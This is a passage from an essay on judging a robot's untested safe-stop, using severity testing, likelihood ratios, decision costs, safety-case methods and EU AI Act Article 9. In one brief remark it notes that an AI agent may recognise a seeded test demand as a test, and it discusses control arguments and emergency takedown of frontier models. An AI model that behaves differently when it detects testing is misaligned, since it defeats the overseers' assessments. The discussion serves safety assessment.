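Mayo and Spanos illustrate the mistake with an invented Ms Rosy, who tests whether an average exceeds 12. Her 100 measurements average 12.3, which is too close to 12 for her test to reject a true average of 12 or less. She concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if it were 12.1, she would get 12.3 or less 84% of the time, so her test could easily have missed a true average slightly above 12.1. The same measurements do give strong evidence that the true average is no more than 13, because one above 13 would almost always have produced a result above 12.3. An assessor should therefore ask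 the manufacturer for an exact claim, because the same test record gives less support to a stronger claim.

### Which explanation made the silence more likely?

The philosopher Elliott Sober analyses absent evidence by comparing likelihoods. An observation favours one explanation over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. This ratio is the part of Bayes' rule that leaves out starting beliefs.

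Let *d* again be the probability that a run contains a demand, and compare a trigger that always works with a dead one. Over *n* runs, a dead trigger is certain to produce no stops, while a working one produces none with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. The likelihood ratio in favour of the dead trigger is therefore 1/(1 − *d*)^*n*.

| Probability of a demand in each run | Ratio in favour of a dead trigger after 100 runs without a stop |
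|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 169 |

If a correct stop would have been evidence that the trigger works, the absence of one must be evidence that it doesn't, though perhaps extremely weak evidence. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore too strong.

The ratio depends on how the testers made their observations. Sober discusses an old example in which every fish in a net is longer than ten inches. If smaller fish can escape through the holes, the catch would look the same whether or not the lake contained small fish. Mild tests are like that net, since they produce no stops whether or not the trigger works.

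Absence of evidence can be useful even when it supports a conclusion only weakly. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* studies a case from paleogeology, where researchers often draw conclusions from not finding things they had little reason to expect to find. Brewer argues that this is justified because it lets them investigate the other assumptions behind a hypothesis. For the robot, a ratio of 1.1 doesn't justify a verdict, but it may be a reason to check whether the scenes were hard enough and whether the sensor was working.

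### Where severity and likelihood disagree

If *d* was 5%, the silence is 169 times as likely with a dead trigger as with a working one. But it is just as likely with a robust system as with a dead trigger, so the silence alone can't show that the robot is unsafe.

Mayo objects to calling a claim well supported merely because the data favour it over one rival, when there are others. Suppose one hypothesis is that all swans are black and another is that 90% are white. A single white swan refutes the first, so it favours the second over it infinitely strongly. Yet nobody should conclude from one bird that 90% of swans are white, because it hardly counts against 30% or 60%. She also quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis that fits the data perfectly, namely that things had to turn out as they did.

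A likelihood theorist can reply that the ratio is meant only to compare two explanations and should not be used as a verdict on one of them. This seems fair, but "unsafe" is a verdict on one explanation, so severity is the better guide to the factual claim. An assessor who wants the probability that the trigger is defective needs both the likelihoods and starting beliefs about every explanation.

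The two approaches also treat the tester's plans differently. Suppose a robot misses 5% of demands and its manufacturer runs 20 series of 59 seeded demands. The chance that a given series contains no misses is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 63%. If the manufacturer submits only a series with no misses, the severity of its claim drops from 95% to 37%. A likelihood theorist who accounts for selection effects, as in the fishing net example, will also allow for this. The two approaches disagree when the manufacturer reports every run but would have kept testing until the results looked good. Mayo thinks this plan weakens the evidence, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the observed results.

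High confidence can also coexist with a weak test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, model an assessor who tests software with an oracle that may be wrong. Correct software passes the tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the assessor is 99.5% sure that the software is correct, but the model's assumptions already made that 98.5% likely before the test. By Mayo's standard the test was poor. If the assessor first insists on a specification that is easy to test against, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the input figures, so the model shows only that high confidence can follow a weak test.

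### Refusing approval without calling the robot dangerous

An assessor can make two mistakes, approving a robot with a defective trigger or refusing one with a sound trigger. Let *q* be the probability that the trigger is defective, *A* the cost of a wrongful approval and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal. Approving has an expected cost of *q* × *A*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *R*. Refusal is therefore the better choice when

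*A* / *R* > (1 − *q*) / *q*.

The first assessor in the third section put *q* at 24.4% after the 100 runs, so refusal is right if a wrongful approval costs more than about 3.1 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal costs €100,000 in lost sales, the assessor should refuse when a wrongful approval would cost more than about €310,000. Before the tests, when *q* was 5%, the ratio was 19 and the threshold was €1.9 million, so the runs made refusal much easier to justify even though nothing went wrong in them.

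| Assessor | Probability of a defective trigger | Refuse if *A*/*R* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The original one, before the tests | 5% | 19 |
| The original one, after 100 runs | 24.4% | 3.1 |
| Admires the controller, after 100 runs | 4.9% | 19 |
| Distrusts the trigger, after 100 runs | 73.3% | 0.36 |

Even when refusal is right, the original assessor shouldn't write that the trigger is defective, since that is about three times as likely to be false as true. The assessor should report that the trigger is probably sound, but that this isn't certain enough. Mayo likewise distinguishes what a test gives evidence for from what to do after it.

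A 24.4% chance that the trigger is defective can account for most of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest averaging the risk if a safety argument is right with the risk if it isn't, weighting each by its probability. In the previous section's example, a sound trigger missed 1% of demands and a defective one missed 20%. The weighted average is 5.6%, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the possible defect.

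The assessor can also test before deciding. If a wrongful approval costs €1 million and a wrongful refusal costs €100,000, approving now has an expected cost of €244,000 and refusing now has one of €75,600. If the assessor first runs 59 seeded demands and approves only if the robot stops correctly on all of them, the expected cost falls to about €34,000 plus the cost of the tests. Nearly all of the €34,000 comes from refusing robots whose sound triggers happen to miss a demand. The tests are worth doing if they cost less than about €42,000. At six minutes each, they would take about six hours.

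The formula doesn't set the value of an injury. A wrongful refusal mostly harms the manufacturer, while a wrongful approval mostly harms workers, so a manufacturer that does the calculation alone may arrive at a lower value for *A* without being dishonest.

### What would show danger directly

The clearest evidence of danger is a run with a labelled demand in which the robot doesn't stop in time. Such a run shows that the robot can fail to stop when it should, regardless of how many quiet runs there are.

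Whether it also shows that the robot is unsafe depends on the limit. Suppose the limit is one injury per robot per 1,000 years of operation, each robot faces one demand a month, and one missed demand in 50 injures someone. A robot that misses a proportion *p* of demands then injures 12 × *p* / 50 people a year on average, which exceeds the limit if *p* is above about 0.42%.

If the testers create a single demand and the robot misses it, *p* is at least 5% with 95% confidence, so the robot injures at least one person every 83 years. That is at least 12 times the limit, so the verdict is "shown unsafe". One miss in 12 demands is also just enough for that verdict. After one miss in 100, *p* could be anywhere from 0.05% to 4.7%, so the verdict is "not shown safe". A regulator might still reject the robot because of the fault that the miss revealed, as in the reactor case.

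A disconnected cable or a sensor that reads too low would also be direct evidence, but only of a defect in the safe-stop. Whether the robot is unsafe would still depend on how often it faces a demand.

### Does this penalise robots that never need to stop?

A manufacturer might object that the best robot would avoid every situation that required a safe-stop, so an assessor who marked a robot down for never stopping would be penalizing good design.

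The objection is right about the factual claim, since a robot that never faces demands is safe even if its trigger doesn't work. But the manufacturer then has to show that demands are very rare, and this takes many quiet runs. For example, without other evidence, it takes about 46,000 quiet runs to show with 90% confidence that fewer than one run in 20,000 contains a missed demand.

Testing the safe-stop as well reduces the number of runs the manufacturer needs from 46,000 to about 3,060. After 3,000 representative runs without a demand, *d* is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. After 59 correct responses to seeded demands, *p* is at most 5% with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in 20,000, and the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 10%. The good controller gets full credit for keeping *d* low.

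This calculation assumes that the robot handles real demands as well as seeded ones, which may be too optimistic for a very careful controller. Such a controller faces only the demands that its precautions failed to prevent, such as a worker emerging from a place the robot had wrongly judged to be empty. If the sensor missed that worker, the trigger may miss them too. The seeded demands should therefore include cases where the controller's usual precautions have failed.

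### Would requiring stops reward oversensitive triggers?

Another objection is that if assessors distrust robots that never stop, manufacturers will make robots that stop more often. Suppose an assessor requires at least five safe-stops in 100 stress runs. The simplest way to comply is to lower the threshold. In the fifth section's example, a threshold of 0.5 produced 2,079 stops, of which only 99 were correct. A manufacturer could also make the controller drive more aggressively so that it really did need to stop, in which case the quota would have made the robot more dangerous.

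This is a good argument against a quota, but assessors can instead require correct responses to seeded demands and limit false stops in scenes that only look dangerous. An oversensitive trigger would exceed that limit. Neither requirement depends on how often the robot stops in ordinary stress tests, so neither would penalize a careful controller for stopping rarely.

The reply leaves some problems open. A trigger tuned to known seeds may fail on new ones, as the gates of Bhardwaj and colleagues did with a new kind of error. An AI agent may also recognise a seeded demand as a test. And testers can only seed situations they have thought of, and they probably would not have thought of a car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it. Seeded demands can show that a safe-stop handles the known cases, but someone still has to judge how much of the danger lies outside them.

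### How safety cases allocate the burden

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it and reviewers look for flaws, so the developer is responsible for any missing test. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version, requires the developer to answer every serious objection or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

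Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this method to the most advanced AI models. Their example is an argument that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. They distinguish such inability arguments from control arguments, in which a model could do harm but safeguards prevent it, and trustworthiness arguments, in which it could do harm but won't. A manufacturer who relies on the robot's careful driving makes something like a trustworthiness argument, and one who relies on the safe-stop makes a control argument. The 100 runs in which the safe-stop never triggered support the trustworthiness argument a little but don't support the control argument.

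Part of the example, whose details are hypothetical, is the claim that a company could make an emergency stop, taking its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to remove the model. The evidence for the last step is a successful test of the emergency procedure and a separate claim that the test was like real conditions. A reviewer might challenge that claim with evidence that people don't follow the procedure under pressure.

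Such a challenge is called a defeater. It can be evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of a missed demand. It can also be a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a faulty test oracle, or a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. A record without stops is most vulnerable to the third kind, because everyone can agree that the robot never stopped and still deny that this shows anything about the trigger.

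Confidence in the whole case is hard to quantify. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment with only seven parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. They doubt that developers can achieve this when the parts involve predictions. They also propose using language models instead of an expert panel to estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong.

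The estimates for the three steps of the emergency stop were 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each step depends on the success of the one before, so it is correct to multiply the three, which gives about 22%. The case is invented, but it shows how quickly moderate doubts compound.

The result also depends on how the parts of the argument are related. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three supporting claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. If the argument needs all three claims and the doubts about them can add up, overall confidence may be only 55%. If the claims are independent and any one of them is enough to support the conclusion, it is 99.7%. Someone who reports a single figure should therefore explain which assumption produced it.

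Averaging confidence across claims is especially risky when the safe-stop is untested. Suppose a safety case rests on 20 equally weighted claims, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 10% in the claim that the safe-stop works. The average is still about 95%. Graydon and Holloway, two critics of such methods, object to this kind of result. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0, reviewers check that every necessary claim is well supported before anyone calculates a probability, so this case would fail that check. That is a good answer if reviewers notice that 100 runs in which the safe-stop never triggered don't support the claim that it works.

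Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for the most advanced AI models, so their developers must decide for themselves when they have done enough.

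### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also puts the burden on the provider of a high-risk system. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance.

Defining metrics in advance makes it harder to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results. But Article 9 doesn't say which metrics to use, and a poor choice could pass a system whose safe-stop doesn't work. A provider could meet the target "no missed demands in 1,000 runs" without creating a single demand. Meeting a target of "no missed demands in 59 seeded demands" would require the safe-stop to work.

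These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help select job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of products already covered by EU safety law. Until the relevant date, a provider has no duty under Article 9 to show that a safe-stop works, although other product safety rules may already require it.
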